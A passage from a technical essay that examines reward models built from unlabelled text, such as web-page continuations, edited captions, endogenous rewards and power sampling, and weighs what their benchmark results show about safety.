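| | Room continuation | Interest continuation | Light continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room prefix | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Interest prefix | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
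| Light prefix | −1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal. Training compares each diagonal score with the other scores in its row, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Write $s_{ij}$ for the reward $r(x_i, y_j)$ in row $i$ and column $j$. A batch of $B$ stretches gives $B(B-1)$ comparisons, and the loss is their average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{B(B-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \log \sigma(s_{ii} - s_{ij}).$$

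The example has six comparisons and a loss of about 0.33. Nearly half of the loss comes from one mistake, the interest prefix scoring higher with the text about light than with its own continuation, so the next update will mostly correct that.

Fan and colleagues add a penalty on large scores, equal to 0.01 times the sum of the average squared score of the true pairs and that of the false pairs. Here it adds less than 0.03 to the loss. It is meant to stop the scores from drifting, since the main loss depends only on their differences, and to keep the model from becoming too confident about noisy data. The data are noisy because the documents form one stream, so a "true" continuation can run over into an unrelated page.

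A batch of 32 gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons. The training set is small, at 11 million tokens. The copies the team published on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, have about 7,000 rows each, which matches 11 million tokens split into stretches of 1,536. One pass in batches of 32 therefore takes roughly 220 updates and makes about 220,000 comparisons.

No one labels any responses, but the text has been filtered. Fan's team took it from FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath, two collections of mathematical web pages, using the subset of each that was rated higher for quality. The team still calls the text "uncurated" in its conclusion. The choice of collection also mattered, since FineMath produced the larger gains.

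### What these comparisons can teach

Every continuation is the chosen response in one row and a rejected response in all the others. If the reward model gave an extra point to any courteous continuation, the loss would fall in that continuation's own row and rise in the others, for no net benefit. A model that ignored the prefix could do no better than give every continuation the same score. So the loss trains the model only to recognise which text belongs with which prefix, not to recognise decent text in general.

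We can work out what an ideal reward model would learn, leaving aside the small penalty. Take a prefix $x$ and two continuations, $a$ and $b$, one true and the other from an unrelated stretch. The probability that $a$ is the true one is

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)\,p(b)}{p(a \mid x)\,p(b) + p(b \mid x)\,p(a)} = \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(a)} - \log\frac{p(b \mid x)}{p(b)}\right),$$

where $p(a)$ is how often $a$ occurs overall. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward

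$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

This quantity, called pointwise mutual information, measures how much more likely a text becomes once we know what came before it. Li and colleagues derive the same result for image captions when the rejected caption belongs to another image. They point out that such a reward can rank an accurate and an inaccurate response equally if both are on topic.

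The reward can even be higher for the worse reply. In the barking dog example, suppose the sensible reply follows the question 2% of the time and makes up 0.01% of all replies, a ratio of 200. The advice to use poison follows the question 0.5% of the time and makes up 0.002% of all replies, a ratio of 250. The advice to use poison gets the higher reward, even though the sensible reply follows the question four times as often.

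This bias is the opposite of ISAAC's, which pulled the model towards bland replies that fit almost any conversation. Here such replies score low because they are common across conversations. This helps usefulness but penalises stock refusals, which fit thousands of prompts equally well.

But the formula describes a limit. A real reward model starts from a network already trained on an enormous amount of text, and 220 updates may do little more than teach it to use what it learned there. Fan's team also scored some of their pairs with a reward model trained on human preferences, and the true continuations scored about 4 points higher on that model's scale. This is unsurprising, because people like relevant answers, and it doesn't show that a model trained to recognise relevance matches people's other preferences.

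### The gains on RewardBench 2

The main test is RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. Most of its items have one good response among four, so guessing scores about 25%. Before training, the scoring head (the new layer that turns the network's activations into a score) has random weights. With five different random heads, the base model Llama 3.2 3B averaged about 26% (95% interval: 22% to 30%).

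The table shows how many percentage points the web text added for that model in different set-ups. Unless a row lists a different setting, the text is FineMath, the batch size is 32, and the cuts can fall in the middle of a sentence.

| Set-up | Mathematics | Safety | Other | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 16.1 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.7 |
| Batch size 16 | 10.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 |
| Batch size 8 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
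| InfiMM-WebMath text | 14.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Cuts only between sentences | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 0.8 |

The last row can't be right if all its numbers come from one model, because the average gain of 0.8 is smaller than every gain it averages. Most likely, each column reports the highest point its own curve reached during training, and Fan and colleagues describe the averages on their project page as peak gains. Peak gains make a method look better than it is, because even a score that varied at random around its starting value would have a peak above it. Finding the peak also requires the benchmark's labelled answers.

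The safety gains are also irregular, rising from 3.4 to 8.3 and then falling to 5.4 as the batch grows, while mathematics improves each time. Each set-up was run only once and starting scores vary by several points, so these results are not good evidence that 16 is the better batch size for safety. The gain on mathematics is large enough to be convincing. The safety gain is probably real too, since it is positive in every row, but its size is very uncertain.

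The reward models trained on web text are weak in absolute terms. The 1B Llama model scored 33.2% and the 3B model 36.2%. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a family of reward models on preference data that people and AI systems curated together, and their 3B Llama model scores 74.7%. If the 3B web-trained model gained the full 7.7 points, it closed about a sixth of the gap between an untrained head and the Skywork model. It still beats some older models trained with labels. One 3B model trained on a well-known set of human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness scores 25.0%, no better than guessing.

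Qwen2.5 7B scored highest, at 57.0%, and Qwen2.5 3B reached 46.2%. Both are instruction-tuned versions, so their developers had already trained them to behave like assistants. Fan and colleagues report that the largest average gain for any model was 7.7 points. Qwen2.5 7B must therefore have started at around 49% or higher, and most of its lead over the Llama models existed before it was trained as a reward model on the mathematical text.

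### Why would text about mathematics help with safety?

Fan's team chose mathematics because it makes transfer easy to identify. The benchmark's reasoning items resemble the training text, but its safety items are very different, so any improvement on safety must come from transfer. The team doesn't claim that mathematical writing is special, and it leaves open what transfers.

Part of the explanation may be that a random head starts at chance, so its accuracy can only go up. It uses almost nothing the network has learned about language. Training on almost any sensible comparison should make its scores depend on whether a reply is coherent and answers the question, which is enough for some safety items. Safety benchmarks often include harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer, where the right choice is to answer rather than refuse.

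Favouring relevance should make responses less safe when the request is truly dangerous, because detailed instructions for making a weapon are much more specific to the question than "I can't help with that". If coherence and relevance explain the gain, it should come mainly from the harmless questions, and the score on dangerous ones should stay flat or drop. Fan and colleagues report safety as a single number, so we can't check this, but anyone with the trained models could check it in an afternoon.

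The effect of moving the cuts also suggests that the reward model learns coherence. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised the safety gain from 1.7 to 5.4 points. Fan and colleagues suggest that such cuts make the rejected continuations harder to tell from the true one, so the reward model has to rely on fine details of meaning. A broken sentence may also give a strong grammatical clue, since only one continuation completes it properly. On either account, the model is learning whether two pieces of text join up. The position of a cut has nothing to do with harm, so it would be unlikely to matter this much if the model were learning moral attitudes from the pages.

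Some of the pages show people behaving well. In one forum thread from the training data, several people patiently explain a passage in Feynman's lectures on physics to someone who is confused by it. A reward model could learn from this that a good continuation addresses the question. It would be much less likely to learn that patience is better than sarcasm, because people in the other rows' threads are patient too.

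The remaining possibility is that the Llama model already represented something like the difference between a responsible and an irresponsible answer, and that training the head on mathematics happened to connect it to that representation. That would be evidence that pretraining teaches models what people prefer, and the mathematical pages would have contributed little. A control could separate the effect of pretraining from that of the mathematical text. Researchers would train one head on mathematics, another on forum quarrels, and a third on pairs in which the "true" continuation is chosen at random. If quarrels and mathematics raised the safety score equally, the text's content would hardly matter. If random pairs also raised it, matching text with its real continuation would hardly matter either. My guess is that coherence and prior knowledge both contribute, but nobody seems to have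 run the control.

### Using the reward to choose and train

In a benchmark, a reward model judges responses that somebody else has collected. Fan's team also used theirs for best-of-N, which means sampling N responses from a language model and keeping the one with the highest score. They tried N up to 32 on two sets of mathematics problems; on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions precisely; and on Toxigen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups.

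In this experiment, Toxigen tested whether a model could recognize hateful statements, not whether it wrote toxic text. Each prompt gave a statement and asked for a yes or no on whether it was hateful, so the reward model helped to pick the correct classification. That skill is useful for moderation, but it differs from answering a hostile user decently, because a model could label every slur correctly and still produce slurs when asked.

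Selection generally improved with N, especially for larger language models. The Skywork models did better in most settings, though the web-trained Qwen 7B matched or beat at least one of them in several, including on Toxigen. Each curve's summary score is again a peak, the highest accuracy at any N. The Qwen model had also been instruction-tuned beforehand, which could well have taught it to recognise hateful statements.

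The team trained the policy with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The language model writes eight answers to each problem, the reward model scores them, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The table shows the percentage of test problems that two instruction-tuned Llama models solved after training with different rewards.

| Reward | 3B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K |
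|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen 7B, untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen 7B, web-trained | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-trained reward model holds up well against Skywork, which is the comparison the paper emphasises. More surprisingly, Qwen with an untrained reward head, its weights still random, raised the 3B model from 26.8% to 39.9% on MATH. That is 86% of the improvement from the web-trained model, and the share on GSM8K is about two thirds. These are the best test results over five passes through the data, so even a useless reward would show a little improvement, but hardly 13 points.

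Training on the web text raised scores in all four columns, by 0.7 to 2.1 points over the untrained head. The smallest gain is about nine of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K's test set, which could be luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for gains in all four columns. Even so, the text contributed only modestly in this experiment, and a large contribution came from elsewhere.

All of the policy training was on mathematics. Nobody has used this reward in place of a human-trained one and then measured whether the language model's answers became less harmful. So there is no direct evidence that reward-based scaling leads to safer behaviour, only that it leads to somewhat better choices among given responses.

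Fan and colleagues show that comparisons cut from web pages can bring a reward model well above chance, and that in mathematics the resulting model is good enough to train with. They also suggest that much of the supervision usually credited to human preferences "may already be latent in large text corpora". The experiments don't separate what is in the corpus from what the pretrained network had already learned, and this distinction matters a great deal for safety. They are careful about the practical conclusion, presenting the method as a way to make human feedback cheaper rather than replace it.

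Even the saving may be smaller than it first appears. According to the appendix, having GPT-4o write and judge the responses in ten common preference datasets would cost about $5,700 for some 849,000 pairs, or less than a cent each. Free comparisons save a lot of money over hiring people, but their main advantage over an AI judge is that they avoid the judge's own errors and the human feedback that went into training it.

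### When the rejected response is an edited copy

If unrelated continuations teach relevance, we could choose rejected responses that are as relevant as the good one but worse in some other way. Li and colleagues did this for images by altering captions. They swapped a colour, number, size or position, reordered or cut sentences, or replaced the ending. They trained only a small scoring head and kept the underlying vision-language model frozen.

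They also tried the direct counterpart of Fan's method, in which the rejected caption describes a different image. The model learned to separate those pairs with 99% accuracy, but it scored 55.9% on the human-labelled Multimodal RewardBench, slightly below the untrained model. It had learned shortcuts based on length and style. Fan's continuations all have the same number of tokens, which rules out the length shortcut and may be why the text version did better.

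Captions written by a model made even worse negatives. A head trained to prefer human captions to the model's own scored 36% on the benchmark, below the 50% expected by chance, and tended to choose captions with more invented details. The two sets of captions differ in author as well as accuracy, and the head learned to recognize who wrote a caption. Using an edited copy of a caption as the negative avoids this because little changes except the error.

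But the choice of edits determines which responses the reward model scores highly, as the two models that tied on a general benchmark show. Li and colleagues sorted the edited captions by how much each edit changed the output of CLIP, an older model that measures how well a caption fits an image. They trained one head on the quarter with the largest changes and another on the quarter with the smallest. (The abstract calls these "halves".) The heads scored 59.7% and 60.3% on the benchmark's main categories. On judging hallucinations (details that aren't in the image), one scored 72.0% and the other 78.4%, but the first did better on reasoning, by 63.4% to 56.8%. In a similar comparison on a 4B model, the head trained on the largest changes scored higher on hallucinations, by 76.5% to 72.1%.

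The two had similar benchmark scores but made different kinds of errors, so the scores gave no basis for choosing between them. The same could easily happen with safety. Two text-trained reward models might tie on RewardBench 2 even though one is much more likely to reward a dangerous answer.

Response length distorted the study's safety scores. On the benchmark's category for safety and bias, the 2B model scored 99.8% and the 8B model 18.7%, although both had the same training recipe. The 2B model gave longer responses lower scores, while the 8B model gave them higher scores, and the category rewards a preference for shorter responses. Li and colleagues therefore exclude the category from their comparisons and state that the method doesn't establish any safety capability. Fan's safety gains need a similar check, since refusals are usually shorter than the answers they replace.

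One further experiment did improve a model's output. Li and colleagues collected the captioning model's own captions, used an automatic check to flag those that mentioned absent objects, and retrained the head on these labelled captions and on right and wrong answers to questions about images. Choosing captions with the retrained head cut the hallucination measure by 5.1 points. The head's accuracy on a second benchmark, VL-RewardBench, was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the 2B head trained on edited captions. The same check was used to label the captions and to measure the improvement, so the result applies to mentions of absent objects, not to accuracy in general.

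This approach still relies on a good deal of human input. People wrote the captions, labelled the benchmark that Li's team used to pick a layer, and listed the objects that the automatic check compares with each caption. The researchers also decided which words to edit, and so what counts as a mistake. A version for safety would need edits that turn a safe response into a harmful one, such as changing "never mix bleach and ammonia" to "always mix bleach and ammonia". Someone would have to choose those edits by judging what is harmful, though one rule could produce thousands of comparisons.

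### Posts, policies and votes

Other methods get their comparisons from richer information than the order of text on a page. *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes PUGC, a method that starts from posts people have written online. PUGC turns a post into a question that the post would answer. The language model writes several responses to this question, and a judge model scores them using the post as a reference. These scores determine the preference pairs.

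The idea is that people write posts to be useful to readers, so a response that agrees with a good post is probably useful too. Nobody labels the new responses, but the judge learned to score them from its own earlier training, and the language model in the main experiments was already instruction-tuned. The reference post also has to be good, because a response should not be rewarded for agreeing with harmful advice.

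*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces POLAR, which first trains a reward model to tell whether two responses came from the same policy, rather than to judge their quality. A policy here is a language model with its particular way of responding. The researchers know which model wrote each response, so these comparisons need no human labels. Afterwards, the reward model gives higher rewards to responses closer to those of a chosen target policy.

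In Li's experiment, the reward failed because the model learned to recognise the author. POLAR uses this ability deliberately, by letting the user choose which author to imitate. Dou and colleagues argue that this avoids two weaknesses of preference labels, which often conflict with one another and have to cover every stage of a policy's training. However, the user still has to decide what is good when choosing the target. If the target is a model that RLHF has made safe, the reward still depends on the judgements of that model's annotators. POLAR's first stage also learns from model-generated text, not web pages, and its second stage uses human preferences.

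GRAM, which Wang, Gan and colleagues introduced in 2025, first trains a reward model on prompts and responses without labels for which response is better, so that the model learns how responses relate to prompts. It then fine-tunes the model on labelled preferences. The unlabelled stage can reduce the number of labels needed, but GRAM can't show that unlabelled text is sufficient, since the finished model has learned from both.

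In 2021, Askell and colleagues added a round of training, called preference model pretraining, between their reward models' ordinary pretraining and the final training on preference labels. This helped the models learn more from each preference label in the final stage. But much of the web data used in the added round came with votes, which are themselves preference labels. The result therefore shows that free labels can replace some of the paid ones, but not that a reward model can learn preferences from unlabelled text.

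## Does next-token prediction already define a reward?

Fan's team needed a short round of training to turn a pretrained network into a reward model. In *Generalist Reward Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim that even this training is unnecessary. (They are not the Li team that edited image captions.) They argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model, which a short formula can extract from the numbers the model computes for each possible next token. They call the result the endogenous reward.

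### From logits to rewards

Reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns as much of a given reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour to infer a reward that would make that behaviour the sensible choice.

To apply this to text, Li and colleagues treat writing as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action $a$ is the next token, and the next state $s'$ is the same text with $a$ added. A standard version of the theory assumes an expert who seeks reward but also keeps some variety in their choices. Such an expert picks each token with probability

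$$p(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_b \exp Q(s,b)}, \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b \exp Q(s,b).$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the reward for token $a$ in state $s$ plus the value of the next state. The value of a state, $V(s)$, is a softened maximum of $Q(s,a)$ over the tokens available in that state.

A language model computes its probabilities in the same way. It produces a number for every possible next token, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and divides by their total. We can therefore read the logits as $Q$. Since $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, the reward follows by subtraction:

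$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s').$$

The paper proves that the logits that best predict the training text also solve the inverse problem. Once $Q$ replaces the reward in that problem, the quantity to maximise is the sum of $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ over the text. Each term equals $\log p(a \mid s)$, so pretraining maximises the same sum.

The proof applies to any training text. A model trained only on the unpleasant forum in the barking dog example would also have an endogenous reward, and that reward would be high for responses that recommend poison.

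### What the rewards add up to

The softmax formula gives $Q(s,a) = \log p(a \mid s) + V(s)$, so the reward for one token is $\log p(a \mid s) + V(s) - V(s')$. When we add these up over a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, every $V$ in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The last $V$ is zero because there is nothing left to write. This leaves

$$\sum_h r(s_h,a_h) = \log p(y \mid x) + V(x).$$

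Because $V(x)$ is the same for every response to the prompt, the endogenous reward ranks complete responses by how likely the model is to write them.

Length alone can make that a bad ranking. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of "Poison it." (counting the end marker) probabilities of 0.02, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The reply then has a probability of 0.004 and a log-probability of about −5.5. A careful reply of 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.6, has a log-probability of about −20.4. The curt reply is therefore about three million times as likely as the careful one.

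The same model could still give careful advice more often than it recommends poison. Ten million careful replies with the same probability would add up to about 1.3%, compared with 0.4% for "Poison it." But the reward scores each exact wording separately, so each careful reply would still score lower than "Poison it." ISAAC partly avoids this problem by grouping replies by meaning before comparing their frequencies.

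The rewards for single tokens are even less informative, because they are partly arbitrary. Suppose we add 5 to every logit just after the word "Talk". The softmax cancels the addition, so the probabilities and the pretraining loss stay the same. But $V$ at that point rises by 5. The next token's reward goes up by 5, because its $Q$ is higher, and the reward for "Talk" goes down by 5, because it leads to a state with a higher $V$. The total reward doesn't change. If we made the change right after the prompt instead, every response's total would rise by 5 and the ranking would stay the same.

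### The expert behind the text

Inverse reinforcement learning needs an expert to learn from, so Li and colleagues assume that an expert wrote the training text and that the expert's choices are the best possible (allowing for some variety) under the true reward. The same algebra then applies to the expert, so the true reward of a response must equal the log-probability that the expert writes it, plus a constant for the prompt. The assumption thus implies that better responses are more common. It is stronger than the safety majority assumption because it must hold for exact wordings, not just for groups of similar replies. On the forum where 80% of replies recommend poison and 20% are sensible, it implies that recommending poison has the higher true reward, by $\log 4$, or about 1.4 points.

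The paper's main theoretical result depends on this assumption. Let $H$ be the length of a response, and let $\varepsilon$ be the largest difference, over all contexts and tokens, between the expert's and the model's log-probabilities. The theorem gives an upper bound on how far a model's true reward falls below the expert's. This bound is proportional to $H^2\varepsilon$ for the base model and to $H\varepsilon$ for a model trained to maximise the endogenous reward.

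The square comes from compounding errors. One bad token puts the model in a context that the expert would not have created, where it is more likely to go wrong again. In the proof, up to $h$ errors can affect token $h$, and the sum $1 + 2 + \dots + H$ grows like $H^2$. For the second bound, the proof compares the true and extracted rewards of whole responses. These rewards differ by at most $\varepsilon$ per token, so the error grows only linearly with $H$.

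Both results are upper limits on the error. A smaller upper limit is encouraging, but it does not prove that the trained model is better than the base model. "Better" also means better by the goals of the people who wrote the text. That may be a reasonable standard for a collection of good mathematical solutions, but it is a poor one for the web as a whole.

### How well it judges responses

Li and colleagues tested the reward on RM-Bench, where a reward model picks the better of two responses and guessing scores 50%. They compared it with the same model prompted to judge the responses, and with reward models that other teams had trained on preference data. The table shows the percentage of correct choices. In the hard pairs, the worse response has the more elaborate style.

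| Judge | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 | 70.2 |
| Same model, judging one response at a time | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 | 64.6 |
| Same model, comparing two responses | 55.1 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 80.4 | 51.7 | 61.4 |
| Skywork 8B, trained on preferences | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
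| Nemotron 340B, trained on preferences | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 | 69.5 |

The first three rows use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, not a base model, so the safety result, which looks impressive for a method that needs no reward training, may partly reflect the model's assistant training. If that training taught it to refuse dangerous requests, it will assign higher likelihood to refusals, and we can't use the result to judge how well likelihood measures safety in a model that has only seen raw text.

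The 0.1-point lead over Skywork means nothing. The two trained reward models' overall scores match the averages of their four subject scores, but the endogenous reward's subject scores average 71.5, so the team probably computed its overall score differently. As on RewardBench 2, some preference-trained models do no better than guessing, including one 13B model that *RM-Bench* (2024) lists at 47.8%.

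The comparison with prompted judges is also less fair than it looks, because the prompts for the two judges in the table allowed only a "yes" or "no" answer. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Llama 3.1 8B Instruct agreed with the preference labels in the UltraFeedback dataset 52% of the time when it had to give a verdict at once, and 68% when it could reason first and several attempts were combined. A gain of that size would be more than enough to overtake the endogenous reward on RM-Bench.

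In their experiments, Li and colleagues also departed from the theory by weighting the token rewards before summing them. On RM-Bench, they multiplied the first token's reward by 1, the second's by 0.93, the third's by 0.93 squared, and so on down to a minimum of 0.03. In a 300-token response, the first 49 tokens get about 65% of the total weight. This greatly reduces the penalty for length. In the example above, ignoring the $V$ terms, the curt reply's lead falls from 15 points to about 1.6.

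But when the weights differ, the $V$ terms no longer cancel, so the score depends on quantities that pretraining leaves arbitrary, and the proof does not cover it. The weighting may also explain some of the success on safety, because refusals are usually recognizable from their first few words. Li's team used different weights for different benchmarks. If they chose those weights based on benchmark accuracy, human labels had some influence on the method.

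### Changing the judgement with a prompt

The endogenous reward also depends on what comes before the response. If we put an instruction in front of the question, the reward becomes the likelihood of the response given both. Li and colleagues see this as a major advantage, since a user could change what the reward favours by rewriting the instruction.

One test of the reward used a dataset in which the preferred answer depends on the reader's field. With a prompt for academic readers, the reward was correct in 76.9% of the academic comparisons. With a prompt for entertainment, it was correct in 72.1% of the entertainment comparisons but only 30.4% of the academic ones. On Multifaceted-Bench, which covers a much wider range of stated preferences, it averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best prompted judge.

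So likelihood can reflect an instruction in the prompt, which is a real improvement on likelihood without one. A prompt asking for careful, considerate advice might well reverse the ranking in the barking dog example. But the person who writes the prompt then supplies the standard, as the people who write a constitution do. A prompt asking for cruelty should work too, since it would make a cruel reply more likely.

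The team also used the reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, with a frozen copy of the same model providing the scores. The average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, with gains ranging from 1.4 points on a hard competition set to 10.7. The experiment did not include training on safety or a control with a random reward. The missing control matters because Fan's team got most of its improvement on MATH from a reward head with random weights.

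Li and colleagues acknowledge that training a model on its own reward could amplify biases from its training data, and they suggest adding occasional human feedback to correct this. In *LC-ERD*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly object that, in reasoning, the endogenous reward measures how likely a step is, not whether it follows logically. They propose sampling several solutions, keeping those whose outcomes pass a check, and rewarding steps that agree with the solutions kept. A program can often do this check in mathematics, but checking whether a reply to someone in distress was safe would first require somebody to define what counts as safe.

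### Maximising likelihood is sharpening

The endogenous reward is $\log p$, where $p$ is the prior's probability of the response, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Training on this reward with the usual KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$, therefore sharpens the prior to a distribution proportional to $p^{\,1+1/\beta}$.

The penalty in Li's mathematics experiment was 0.01, which would give an exponent of 101 with the unweighted reward. A response that started out twice as likely as another would end up about $10^{30}$ times as likely. Real training moves in this direction but stops far short of it.

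If the process is repeated with a penalty, each round sharpens the result of the previous one. At $\beta = 1$, the exponent goes from 2 to 4 to 8, so any bias towards a common but harmful reply keeps growing. Li and colleagues say that repeating the process can't help because the trained model is already optimal for its own reward, but that is true only without a penalty.

### Sharpening without training

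We can sample from a sharpened distribution without training the model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, draw responses directly from a distribution proportional to $p^\alpha$, usually with $\alpha = 4$, which corresponds to $\beta = 1/3$ in the formula above.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, the usual way to make a model's output less random. A low temperature raises the probabilities of single tokens to a power and rescales them at each step. Power sampling does this to the probabilities of whole responses. For example, suppose a model replies "Poison its food" 40% of the time. The other 60% of its replies begin with "Talk" and are split equally among three wordings, each with a probability of 20%.

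With $\alpha = 2$, low temperature squares the probabilities of the first words. "Poison" gets a weight of 0.16 and "Talk" gets 0.36, so the share of poison replies falls from 40% to 31%. Power sampling squares the probabilities of the complete replies. The poison reply again gets 0.16, but the three sensible ones get 0.04 each, or 0.12 in total, so the poison share rises to 57%. With $\alpha = 4$, the poison share is 16% under low temperature and 84% under power sampling.

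Karan and Du consider this behaviour an advantage for reasoning. In a mathematics problem, a tempting first step may lead to many mediocre continuations, while the right step leads to one to which the model assigns a high probability. Power sampling favours the right step. But the same sharpening also favours a stock insult or a slogan, which has only one wording, over good advice, which can be worded in many decent ways.

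Sampling from $p^\alpha$ exactly would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. The algorithm avoids this with Metropolis–Hastings, an old method that only needs to compare two candidates at a time:

1. Write a block of 192 tokens, using the base model at a low temperature.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far, and rewrite everything from there to the end of the block.
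3. Compare the old and new versions. Accept the new one with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(\text{new})^\alpha\; q(\text{old} \mid \text{new})}{p(\text{old})^\alpha\; q(\text{new} \mid \text{old})}\right\},$$

where $q$ is the chance of proposing one version from the other.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then move on to the next block.

Correcting by $q$ stops the sampler from favouring versions merely because the rewriting step produces them often. With enough repetitions, the samples follow $p^\alpha$. On MATH500, the method generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

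The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model. The first three columns show the percentage of correct answers in mathematics, programming and science. AlpacaEval measures general helpfulness as a win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which is also the judge.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.1 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
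| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.6 |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.6 |

These are large gains for a method that leaves the model unchanged and uses no labels. Low temperature accounts for much of the improvement, including 13 of the 21 points on MATH500. Power sampling improves on low temperature in every column, comes close to reinforcement learning on mathematics, and beats it on programming. This is good evidence that base models can do more than ordinary sampling shows.

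Later results are mixed. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested power sampling with another base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. On 90 older problems, it scored 10.0%, the same as ordinary sampling and below the 11.1% from always choosing the likeliest token. On 30 newer problems, it scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for the likeliest token. The share of responses that ended in repetition nearly doubled, from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a likelihood reward would be expected to fail in this way.

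Other teams have focused on reducing the computation needed. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that sharpening matters mostly at a few uncertain points in a response, and they rewrite from those points instead of from random positions. *Power-SMC* (2026) builds the sample one token at a time and reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed.

None of these papers reports a test on safety. A simple one would be to sample a base model's replies to hostile or dangerous prompts at several values of $\alpha$ and have people judge them. If replies became safer as $\alpha$ rose, that would directly support the idea that the most likely text is safer. It would also help to separate prompts with one standard bad answer from those with many, since the example above suggests that power sampling will do worst when there is one standard bad answer.

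### Why likelihood can be a poor judge

Some evidence on the weaknesses of likelihood comes from reward models trained on preferences. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compare two ways of computing a reward from the same network. An explicit reward model adds a layer on top and reads the score from the network's internal representation of the response. An implicit one uses the probabilities themselves:

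$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model before preference training, and $\beta$ is just a scaling constant. The researchers trained both kinds on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss.

In a small controlled experiment, the preferred responses agreed with a statement and the rejected ones disagreed. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned the training responses perfectly. The researchers then reworded the responses without changing their meaning. The explicit models still got everything right, but the implicit ones consistently chose the rejected responses and scored about 2%, far worse than guessing.

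The cause is how training changes the scores. Training an explicit model raises the reward of any response whose internal representation resembles that of a preferred one. Training an implicit model has to raise the probability of particular tokens. Because the probabilities at each step must add up to one, making "Yes" a more likely opening may make "Certainly" less likely, even though it means the same.

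The gap was smaller on realistic data. After training on UltraFeedback, explicit models averaged 75.2% on new examples of the same kind, and implicit models averaged 64.6%. On paraphrases and translations, the scores were 66.5% and 60.2%. But on mathematics and code, which are far from the training data, the implicit models did better, by 72.0% to 62.1%. So implicit rewards are more sensitive to wording, but not worse at everything.

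Razin and colleagues also rule out the popular explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained one to recognise routes that visit every point in a network exactly once. It identified correct routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any.

This bears only indirectly on the endogenous reward. Before preference training, $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so the implicit reward is zero for every response. The implicit reward measures what preference training changed, not what the model learned in pretraining, as the endogenous reward does. The gap persisted when the researchers removed the reference model, which brings the formula closer to Li's, but the models had still learned from preference pairs. The 2% result came from training on only four preferred and four rejected responses. A base model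 has read a vast number of ways to say yes, so we shouldn't expect it to fail so badly.

The dependence on exact wording should carry over, though, because it comes from using the probability of a particular string as the score. Researchers could measure it by writing several paraphrases of a safe reply and an unsafe one, then checking how often the base model's ranking changes with the wording.

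The researchers found a direction in the models' internal representations that separated agreement from disagreement in the training responses, then applied it to the paraphrases. It sorted about 97% of the pairs correctly in base models and all of them in instruction-tuned ones. Base models therefore already represented the distinction, largely independently of wording, but the researchers needed labelled examples to find it.

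## How much safe behaviour can be elicited from a base model?

If base models represent safe conduct the way Razin's models represented agreement, it matters how little human guidance is needed to elicit it. Elicitation methods work on the trained model and don't change the corpus. People still have to supply some input, ranging from worked answers down to a single word.

### Worked answers in the prompt

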